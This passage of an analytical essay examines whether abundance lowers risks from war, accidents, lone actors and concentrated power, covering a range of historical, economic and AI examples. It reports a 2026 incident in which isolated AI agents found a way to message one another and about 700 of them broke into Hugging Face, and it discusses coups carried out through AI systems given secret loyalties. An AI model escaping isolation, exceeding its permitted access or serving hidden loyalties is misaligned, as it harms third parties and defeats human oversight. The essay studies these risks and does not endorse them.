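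Abundance could still help, because A could make B much richer by giving up a small share of its wealth. After a thousandfold expansion, A could give B 1 per cent of the total and make it 20 times as rich as it was at the start. But B has to believe that A will do so. Suppose a preventive war would leave B with half of its present wealth, while waiting would leave it with a hundredth if A broke its word. With logarithmic utility, a promise that B can keep what it has would be enough to prevent war only if B thinks A is at least 85 per cent likely to honour it. If A promises B half of the total after a thousandfold expansion, 34 per cent is enough.

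The figures are invented, but they show how abundance can reduce the trust that peace requires without removing the need for trust. A government that thought conquest much worse than poverty would demand better odds. As Fearon describes, a rising state can improve the odds by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new power. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. By the same logic, even a small concession is risky if it makes the rival more powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more.

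*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds the costs of peace to Fearon's list. If a rivalry forces two states to keep huge armies for decades, a war that ended the rivalry might look cheaper than continuing to pay for them. A rich state can afford a given arsenal more easily, but because military strength is relative, two rich rivals may spend their extra wealth on bigger arsenals.

### When striking first pays

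A commitment problem can also arise between equals. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

Suppose again that war costs each state 20 dollars of a 100-dollar prize, and that A has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first but only 30 per cent if B does. A then expects to gain 55 dollars by striking first, and B, which wins 70 per cent of the time when it goes first, expects to gain 50. Neither will hold back for less, so peace would require 105 dollars when there are only 100 to divide. If war cost each state 30 dollars, peace would require only 85. So here, too, having more to lose makes a stable peace easier.

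Bostrom calls the extreme version of this situation a "safe first strike". It is his main example of a Type-2a vulnerability, a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Unlike easy nukes, a safe first strike is dangerous even if only two governments can carry it out and both are led by ordinary politicians, because fear of the other side is enough to motivate an attack.

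Bostrom illustrates this by changing a few facts about the Cold War. Suppose submarines had been easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could have counted on retaliating. Whichever struck first would have escaped fairly lightly, or at least believed it would, and the other would have been destroyed. He thinks mutual fear could then easily have led to all-out war.

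Fearon doubts that the advantage of going first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders believed strongly in that advantage in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage mostly makes other causes of war more dangerous by leaving fewer deals that both sides can trust. His doubts apply less strongly to Bostrom's case, where a state could expect to destroy its enemy in an afternoon, unlike in 1914.

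Having more to lose does little to deter a state that believes it can strike first safely, because it expects to keep what it has. It may even see waiting as the greater risk. Cheap technology could also make such a strike more feasible, for instance if sensors became so plentiful that a navy could fill the oceans with them and follow every submarine.

Bostrom adds that some new technology could make conquest profitable again. If automated factories could make almost anything from raw materials and energy, those materials might become more valuable. If technology allowed populations to grow much larger, farmland might become vital again (he cites Drexler 1986). States would then have more reason to fight over land and mines, even though manufactured goods would be plentiful.

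### Has prosperity kept the peace between states?

Wars between states are rarer than civil wars, so researchers usually study "militarized disputes", which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) concluded that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all make disputes and wars less likely. He also claimed that these factors explain the democratic peace, the well-known pattern that democracies rarely fight one another. On his account, the pattern exists because democracies tend to have developed market economies.

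In *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, McDonald likewise found that capitalism has done more for peace than democracy has, and recommended that the United States promote economic liberalization abroad rather than democracy. If this finding is right, growth through open markets should make wars between states less common.

Other researchers think democracy matters in its own right. *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (Dafoe 2011) traces Gartzke's result partly to the data he left out, including certain communist countries and everything before 1966, and partly to his statistical adjustments for region. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests whether economic factors are tied closely enough to democracy to explain the democratic peace. Of the economic measures taken from Gartzke, only financial openness in the 1980s passes this test, and only for one type of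 dispute and one way of measuring democracy.

These criticisms damage the claim that markets explain the democratic peace. They are much weaker evidence that wealth and trade have no effect of their own. But if democracy, rather than wealth or trade, keeps states from fighting, a rich autocracy may be no less dangerous to its neighbours than a poor one.

Conclusions about catastrophe are hard to draw from either side's results, because most militarized disputes are minor, and a factor that prevents clashes between patrol boats may not prevent a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons may themselves have kept the peace between the largest economies since 1945. Wealth also pays for wars as well as discouraging them. The United States could afford to send armies to Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, although it did not need farmland there.

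The great powers of 1914 were closely connected by trade and investment. Four years earlier, the British writer Norman Angell had argued in a bestseller that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth depends on credit and commerce that an invader would wreck. He was largely right about the costs, but the powers went to war anyway. Understanding his argument perfectly would not have removed German fears about Russia's growing strength, since a government can know that war will make it poorer and still expect worse from waiting.

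### The United States and China

Drexler's claim that the prospect of abundance softens rivalry now has a partial test, because two great powers expect artificial intelligence to create enormous wealth. In its July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", the White House predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, but it also called for unchallenged American dominance in technology. The United States had already begun restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, citing their military uses.

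China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Despite their countries' rivalry, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

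Expecting great wealth has evidently not ended the competition between the two countries. Drexler's argument could still hold, because it is about parties who can count on a share of the wealth, and neither country had offered the other a share. The American plan also treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, and two countries can't both be in the lead.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's causes of war to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what software runs inside it, so each side may misjudge the other's progress, though spies could reduce the uncertainty. The essay treats commitment as the more serious problem. It estimates a chance above 50 per cent that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain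 a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rest of the world couldn't hold it to its promises. Its rivals might therefore attack before it finished building the system.

On this account, other countries would gladly share in the wealth from superintelligence. They would attack only because they couldn't be sure of getting a share or staying independent. The prospect of abundance then helps peace by making a credible offer to share more attractive, but it also harms peace by making each side more certain that the race is worth winning.

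The 50 per cent figure is a personal estimate, and the argument weakens quickly if the leader's advantage would be smaller or slower to arrive. A rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would keep some power to enforce a bargain. Those weapons also make attacking first very dangerous. In the earlier calculation, B was tempted to fight because it expected to keep half of its wealth. If B expected a nuclear war to leave it with only a hundredth of its wealth, the same as if A broke its promise, it would do better to wait, however little it trusted A. The greater danger may be a limited attack, such as sabotage of a data centre, that seems to carry little risk and then escalates.

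The essay suggests two ways to make promises more believable. Much better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, and developers could build a superintelligence that refused to help its own country overpower others. A foreign government would still need a way to verify that refusal. The essay also favours letting rivals know more about each other's AI, though it acknowledges that a government might become more willing to attack if it learned how far behind it was.

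## Accidents, lone decisions and side effects

A catastrophe could happen even if every person and government were peaceful. A machine might fail, one well-meaning person might take a risk that everybody else would have refused, or billions of people might each do something nearly harmless that is ruinous in total. Abundance can't prevent these catastrophes by removing a motive for harm, because nobody involved has one. But it lets more people use powerful technology and gives them more money to spend on using it safely.

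### Learning from crashes

The expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by the chance of failure per use. If people use a technology 100 times as often and each use is 40 times less likely to fail, there will be 2.5 times as many accidents on average.

Aviation has done much better than that. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that someone boarding a commercial flight had a one in 350,000 chance of dying on it in 1968–77 and a one in 13.7 million chance in 2018–22, a risk about 39 times lower. Airlines carried about 400 million passengers in 1973 and 4.5 billion in 2019, roughly eleven times as many, so on these figures annual deaths should have fallen by about 70 per cent.

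Wealth helped make flying safer, because airlines could afford radar, simulators and more reliable engines. Engineers also learned from crashes what to fix. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. British investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside the fuselage until it burst, and found that repeated pressurization was cracking the metal. Aircraft makers have designed against such cracking ever since.

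People can learn this way only if accidents are small enough to survive and common enough to study. *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, *F.A.S. Public Interest Report*, describes how a committee of the society raised this point about nuclear power. The committee wanted to know whether the chance of a reactor accident falls steeply as accidents get worse, as it does with aircraft. If so, engineers could learn from small failures and make reactors safer, but otherwise the first accident they learn from might be a disaster.

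### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling will eventually fail badly, however careful their operators are. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. In such a system, several small faults will sooner or later combine into what Perrow calls a system accident.

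His main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out because the valve had been sent a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument made them think the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

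Four years earlier, a worker's candle had started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled two safety systems at once. Norman Rasmussen, who had led a government study of reactor risks, said the fire supported his methods. His study had predicted that both systems would be down together for one hour in every 50,000, and with the fire, the actual figure was five hours in 300,000, or one in 60,000. But one fire is weak evidence for such a precise figure, since a second like it would have doubled the rate. The physicist Henry Kendall pointed out that if the reactor had been losing coolant at the time, a meltdown would have been almost certain.

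Nuclear weapons have had similar accidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and somebody had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who tells the story in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found many such near misses and largely agreed with Perrow.

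If Perrow is right, money doesn't always buy safety, because every backup and alarm is one more part that can interact with the others. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues were more optimistic. They studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that both ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Both trained constantly and kept spare staff, and the carriers let even junior sailors stop a landing that looked unsafe.

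Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet flying became far safer. His theory is better at explaining why the risk never reaches zero than at predicting how large it is. A very small remaining risk is acceptable for an airline, but it may not be for a system whose failure could kill a billion people.

Cheap machine labour can make an accident of this kind larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiring 700 human hackers would have cost a great deal, and some of them would probably have objected. OpenAI's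 *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that, to solve hard tasks, resorted to methods their developers didn't want. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### When the first failure may be the last

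In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, realised that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. According to Bostrom, Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that this wouldn't happen. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed the result.

Nine years later, American scientists calculated that a new type of hydrogen bomb would explode with a force of about 6 megatons, and certainly no more than 8. The actual force was 15 megatons, because the bomb contained two forms of lithium and the scientists had wrongly assumed that only one would react. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists survived this mistake and could learn from it. If the air had been easy to ignite and Teller's colleagues had made a similar mistake, nobody would have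 been left to correct it.

Bostrom calls this kind of danger a Type-0 vulnerability, in which discovering a technology usually leads to accidental devastation because of a hidden risk. He gives the example of a particle accelerator that turns the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but he points out that their analysis could contain a flaw. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in 10,000 is badly wrong, the possibility of a mistake is the bigger worry.

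A rich society can afford to spend more on checking for dangers, but rivalry may stop it from taking the time. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the American project would have wanted to wait, but they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first, so they might have gone ahead. If an accident had followed, rivalry would have helped to cause it. Abundance could therefore prevent some accidents indirectly, if it made rivals less afraid of falling behind.

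### Escapes from laboratories

An accident in a biology laboratory can become a catastrophe if an infected worker starts an epidemic. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) identifies 309 people, from journals and news reports, who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, which draws on the same review, reports that staff made procedural errors in 69.3 per cent of the incidents.

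The true number is certainly higher. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 cases. Three more years can hardly explain why the count more than doubled, so the total probably depends heavily on how researchers search. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no existing list is complete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on people reporting their own accidents.

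The United States has better figures for the germs and toxins it regulates most strictly. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the Centers for Disease Control received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 involved infections, and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 workers had approved access to these materials in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, there was about one reported infection a year for every 6,800 workers.

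Practice and better equipment have made laboratory work safer. Early researchers often sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth, and some caught typhoid that way. Fatal bacterial infections fell sharply after laboratories began using better safety cabinets in the 1960s. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* reports a gradual decline in known infections since 1965. It also notes that surveys have not recorded how many people were at risk, so nobody can calculate how much each worker's risk fell.

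These counts reveal little about the chance of a pandemic, which depends on rare escapes of germs that spread easily. A few accidents have reached the public:

- In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.
- After the SARS epidemic of 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in laboratories. In Beijing it spread to other people in 2004, and a researcher's mother died.
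- The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Many scientists therefore suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed. If it came from a laboratory, that accident killed far more people than all other recorded laboratory accidents combined, and the average harm per accident is vastly greater than one would estimate from the lists.

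Wealth pays for more laboratories as well as safer ones. The United States alone had 1,362 laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2008. If the number of such laboratories grows tenfold and each becomes five times safer, the expected number of pathogen escapes doubles.

### The unilateralist's curse

A single well-meaning person can sometimes cause a disaster through bad judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They show that if every member cares only about the common good and acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

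The unilateralist's curse arises because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If publication would do harm, most members may see this, but a single member who doesn't can still publish. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to the winner's curse at an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

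If each of *n* people has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

This is about 5 per cent for 5 people, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99 per cent for 500. It rises with the size of the group even though the members are no less careful or kind. Making each member richer wouldn't lower it, since none of them is acting for gain.

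If all 100 people rely on the same report instead of judging independently, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake stays much closer to 1 per cent. Sharing information therefore weakens the curse, although it can be dangerous when the information itself is hazardous.

Schubert (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, released about two dozen for hunting in 1859, and their descendants overran much of the continent. Schubert also gives the example of a single country deciding to cool the planet by geoengineering. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost a little over $2 billion a year at first. Dozens of governments could already afford that, and economic growth will increase their number.

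Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. One way to apply it is to vote. If five people each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a step, the chance that at least three of them do is only about one in 100,000. But voting can block good ideas. If a step would be beneficial and each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of seeing this, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one would take it, but only a 16 per cent chance that a majority would vote for it.

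*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, emphasizes this cost. It notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many valuable discoveries and exposures of wrongdoing came from people who ignored the majority. This is a good argument against applying the principle to everything, but a much weaker one against applying it to steps that nobody can undo. A society can recover from most bad inventions and bad books, but not from the release of a germ that kills everyone, and the past lone decisions we can study are all ones that people survived.

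### The sum of many harmless acts

Dangerous global warming comes from a great many people doing things like driving to work, each for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and each adding too little to cause it alone. Bostrom uses the term "Type-2b vulnerability" for a level of technology at which so many people have reasons to do something slightly damaging that the combined effect devastates civilization.

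Suppose a journey is worth 10 dollars to the driver and does 20 dollars' worth of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The driver's own share of the damage is far too small to notice, so it makes sense for them to go. But if all 8 billion people make one such journey, each gains 10 dollars and loses 20.

Bostrom imagines a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Fossil fuels in this world are also more plentiful and easier to extract, which adds to the danger by encouraging people to burn more of them. Even then, he thinks the warming might threaten civilization only if geoengineering couldn't work. He doesn't claim that actual global warming is this severe.

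Cheaper energy generally leads people to use more of it. When greater efficiency lowers the cost, economists call this the rebound effect. An engine that needs half as much fuel per kilometre would halve fuel use if people drove the same distance. If they drive 20 per cent more because driving is cheaper, fuel use falls by only 40 per cent, and a fifth of the expected saving is lost. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a stronger version in 1865. Better steam engines had increased Britain's total coal use because they made steam power worth using in many more places.

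Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimate that light in Britain cost about 1/3,000 as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that the average person used about 6,500 times as much of it. People had also become about fifteen times richer, so the lower price explains only part of the increase.

Rebounds aren't usually that large once people have most of what they want. Steve Sorrell and his colleagues concluded in 2009 that the direct rebound for uses such as household heating and driving in rich countries was generally below 30 per cent. In a 2021 review, Paul Brockway and his colleagues also counted effects on the rest of the economy, such as what people do with the money they save, and suggested that these could cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

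If the energy is clean, using more of it needn't warm the climate much. Two well-known environmentalists of the 1970s thought that cheap, clean energy would be dangerous anyway. One of them, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, wrote in the same 1975 issue of the F.A.S. Public Interest Report that giving society such energy at the time would be "the moral equivalent of giving an idiot child a machine gun". He asked readers to assume that nuclear power had become cheap, safe and clean, and he accepted that it would reduce carbon dioxide and oil pollution. But he thought people would use the energy to pave, mine and farm every last bit of the planet, until they had wrecked the natural systems that provide food, clean water and breathable air.

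The physicist Amory Lovins, then the British representative of Friends of the Earth, made a similar argument about nuclear fusion in late 1977, in Mother Earth News' *The Plowboy Interview*. He said it would be "little short of disastrous" to discover a clean, cheap and abundant source of energy, because people would lack the discipline to use it with restraint. He wanted sources that met people's needs without giving them enough concentrated energy to harm the Earth or one another. He also worried that neutrons from fusion reactors could help to make material for bombs.

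The newsletter's editors noticed that Ehrlich's argument counted equally against cheap solar power, and asked whether it would condemn people in poor countries to live without enough energy for a decent life. Ehrlich's best reply was that Sweden used only 49 per cent as much energy per person as the United States, at a slightly higher standard of living as economists measure it. That shows Americans would lose little by using less energy, but it doesn't explain how Indians or Nigerians could escape poverty without using more.

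Ehrlich also worried that waste heat would disrupt the weather within about a century if world energy use grew by 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, energy use would have grown more than fivefold by now, but it has grown only about two and a half times. His main prediction hasn't had a proper test, because energy has never become as cheap and clean as he supposed. He seems too confident about what people would do with it. They could pave more land, but they could also desalinate water, recycle metals that are now too expensive to recover, or grow more food on fewer fields. Their choice would depend on prices, laws and how much they cared about the land.

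Ehrlich's list of disasters included the destruction of the ozone layer, which was a real danger. Refrigerators and spray cans were releasing chemicals that destroyed ozone, though no single can did noticeable harm. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The phase-out was easier because a few large companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes soon became affordable. Energy is much harder to deal with because almost everyone uses it in almost everything they do.

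## Rulers who need fewer people

The unilateralist's curse arises because one person can act alone, but rulers normally need other people to carry out their orders. In March 1920, a brigade of German marines occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The elected government fled, but millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him any money. He gave up after four days.

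*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that all states have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper argues that a major reason governments built schools and extended political rights was that they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

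The need for cooperation constrains tyrants, and the technology that makes goods plentiful could remove that constraint. If machines produce nearly everything, a strike would stop little production. If a government gets its money from the profits of automated companies, it loses little when its citizens are sick or uneducated. If machines also do the policing and the fighting, rulers don't have to persuade soldiers to shoot. A small group that controlled the machines could then seize power, or keep it, against the wishes of everyone else.

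Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 20 officers, and each independently has a one in ten chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If machines reduce the number of officers needed to two, the chance that both obey is 81 per cent.

Officers watch one another, and a ruler can often replace those who refuse orders. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. Refusal protects people only if it spreads faster than the ruler can replace those who refuse, and replacing them would be easiest with machines that anyone can copy.

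### Coups with few conspirators

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could make coups much more likely to succeed, even in established democracies. The report considers coups by heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

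A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could give an AI a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden until armies and ministries relied on the system. A few people might also have sole use of the most capable AI for a time, and use it to do the work of millions of experts on strategy, propaganda or weapons.

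Each of these plans fails if the AI disobeys. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using methods their developers didn't want, so a plotter in 2026 would be relying on AI that behaves unpredictably. Developers have good reasons for trying hard to make AI more controllable, but success would also help a plotter. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions.

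Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, similarly argues that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to object to. He proposes a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and wants courts and legislatures to oversee such weapons, perhaps through an off switch that judges control. He also warns that AI companies, one of which he runs, could seize power as the East India Company once did, and doubts that such AI can be safely entrusted entirely to either governments or companies.

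All these proposals try to restore the old constraint on rulers by making machines, or the people who supervise them, able to refuse orders. They would do the most good if governments adopted them before automating their forces, because afterwards the people the rules are meant to restrain would have the power to change them.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to the same result that involves no plot. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. People therefore influence the economy both as workers whom companies need and as customers whom they have to please. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. People then lose their wages and, as a result, much of their influence as customers. Governments face similar pressure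 from rival states to automate their administration and defence.

Abundance could hide this process. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps because the government pays them an income, while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards zero. They still vote, but politicians rely on AI to write the laws and explain them. In the paper's simple model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, a decade of rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

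In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if the economy no longer needs them. He also worries about private fortunes, and expects AI to create some worth several trillion dollars. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2 per cent of American GDP, or roughly 600 billion dollars today, and Elon Musk already had about 700 billion.

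Some evidence suggests that people can keep their political rights after they stop being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its citizens kept their rights although the army no longer needed most of them. But those citizens still worked and paid taxes, and pensioners have the support of younger people who expect to retire themselves. Every country so far has depended on its people for at least one of work, taxes and military service.

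*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share this assumption. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress. Angry voters might ban the technology while they still had the power to do so, or unrest might wreck the economy that was supposed to become independent of people. Either would be more likely if jobs disappeared quickly, because people would notice.

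### Oppression that never ends

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, and so would an "unrecoverable dystopia", a world in which civilization survives but can never escape a terrible form of society. A few people might impose such a world on the rest, for example through an AI-enabled coup. Ord also thinks one could arise even if nobody wanted it, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

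Oppression has been common, but no regime has covered the world or lasted for ever. The economist Bryan Caplan considers why in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed the terror. People in communist countries could also see that life was better elsewhere. Caplan thinks technology could help a regime to keep the same leaders or choose equally ruthless successors, and that people under a world government would have no freer neighbours to compare themselves with. He guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

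To be permanent, a regime would need a very low chance of falling each year. A regime with a 1 per cent yearly chance of falling has an even chance of lasting 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union lasted. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly chance of about one in 14,000. Automated police might prevent strikes, mutinies and uprisings, but the regime would also have to survive quarrels among its leaders, faults in its machines and, unless it ruled everywhere, foreign enemies.

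Whether a comfortable dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define it in terms of welfare, and well-fed subjects with good doctors might not have lost enough welfare to qualify. Kulveit and colleagues, who cite Ord, would count it, because humanity would have lost the ability to use its resources for ends it chose. Material abundance makes this disagreement more important, because the richer a permanent regime's subjects are, the more the case against it depends on the value of freedom and of the better futures it would prevent.

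### States that live from oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the most common kind relies on oil revenue. If rulers share power mainly because they need taxpayers, these states should be less democratic than others.

Michael Ross found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and estimated that oil dependence as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. He argued that oil governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, which gives people less cause to demand a say, and that they can pay for strong security forces. Oil-based growth also creates few of the skilled jobs that gave workers bargaining power elsewhere.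 In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals.

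Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. When they allowed for this change, Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil hindered democracy in the later period. The reply is convincing because the theory concerns money that rulers control, not oil in the ground. It would be more convincing if Ross had predicted the change before seeing the data. Anar Ahmadov, who combined 246 estimates from 29 studies in 2014, found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but it varied considerably between regions.

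Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It kept taxing its citizens heavily and put much of the oil money into a public fund that its parliament oversees. So wealth that a government can collect without relying on its people seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it turns democracies into autocracies.

Rulers of oil states also still need human soldiers. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, some of Muammar Gaddafi's troops changed sides, and he lost power despite his oil revenue, though NATO's bombing was a major factor. The evidence from oil states therefore shows only what happens when rulers need fewer taxpayers and local workers. A ruler with automated forces would need even fewer people, and the effect might be considerably larger than 1.5 points.

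### Why rich democracies have lasted

Evidence about income in general looks much more encouraging. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 prices, had an expected lifespan of about eight years. No democracy had ever fallen at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, although 32 democracies had spent a total of 736 years above it.

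If each year were independent, a record of no failures in 736 years would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 0.4 per cent, or a one in three chance of collapse over a century. There have since been less clear-cut cases. Thailand had a coup in 2006, at an income close to Argentina's. The research institute V-Dem reclassified Hungary, which was about twice as rich, as an "electoral autocracy" in 2020, after its elected government had gradually weakened the courts and the press.

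In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that a country became more democratic as its income rose, once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Some countries' histories may have made them both rich and democratic. If so, a sudden windfall wouldn't make an unstable democracy as secure as those countries' democracies.

Przeworski later gave an explanation similar to Drexler's argument about rival states. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them, so the losers of an election have less to gain by fighting for control of the government. They prefer to wait for the next election, because a failed coup could leave them under a dictatorship. This reasoning holds only if the groups strong enough to overthrow a democracy already have a comfortable share of its wealth and expect to keep it.

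Average income doesn't show whether rulers need many people's work. If 10 million people produce 50,000 dollars each, GDP per person is 50,000 dollars. It would be the same if one person owned machines that produced the whole 500 billion and everybody else had nothing. In nearly all the rich democracies in Przeworski and Limongi's data, wealth came largely from the work of millions of skilled people, and a general who seized power couldn't make them work well by force. Automated factories would be more like oil wells, which keep producing for whoever captures them. The survival of rich democracies is therefore evidence about the effects of wealth that many people hold and help create, but weak evidence about the effects of wealth in general.

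### A ruler who can afford to be generous

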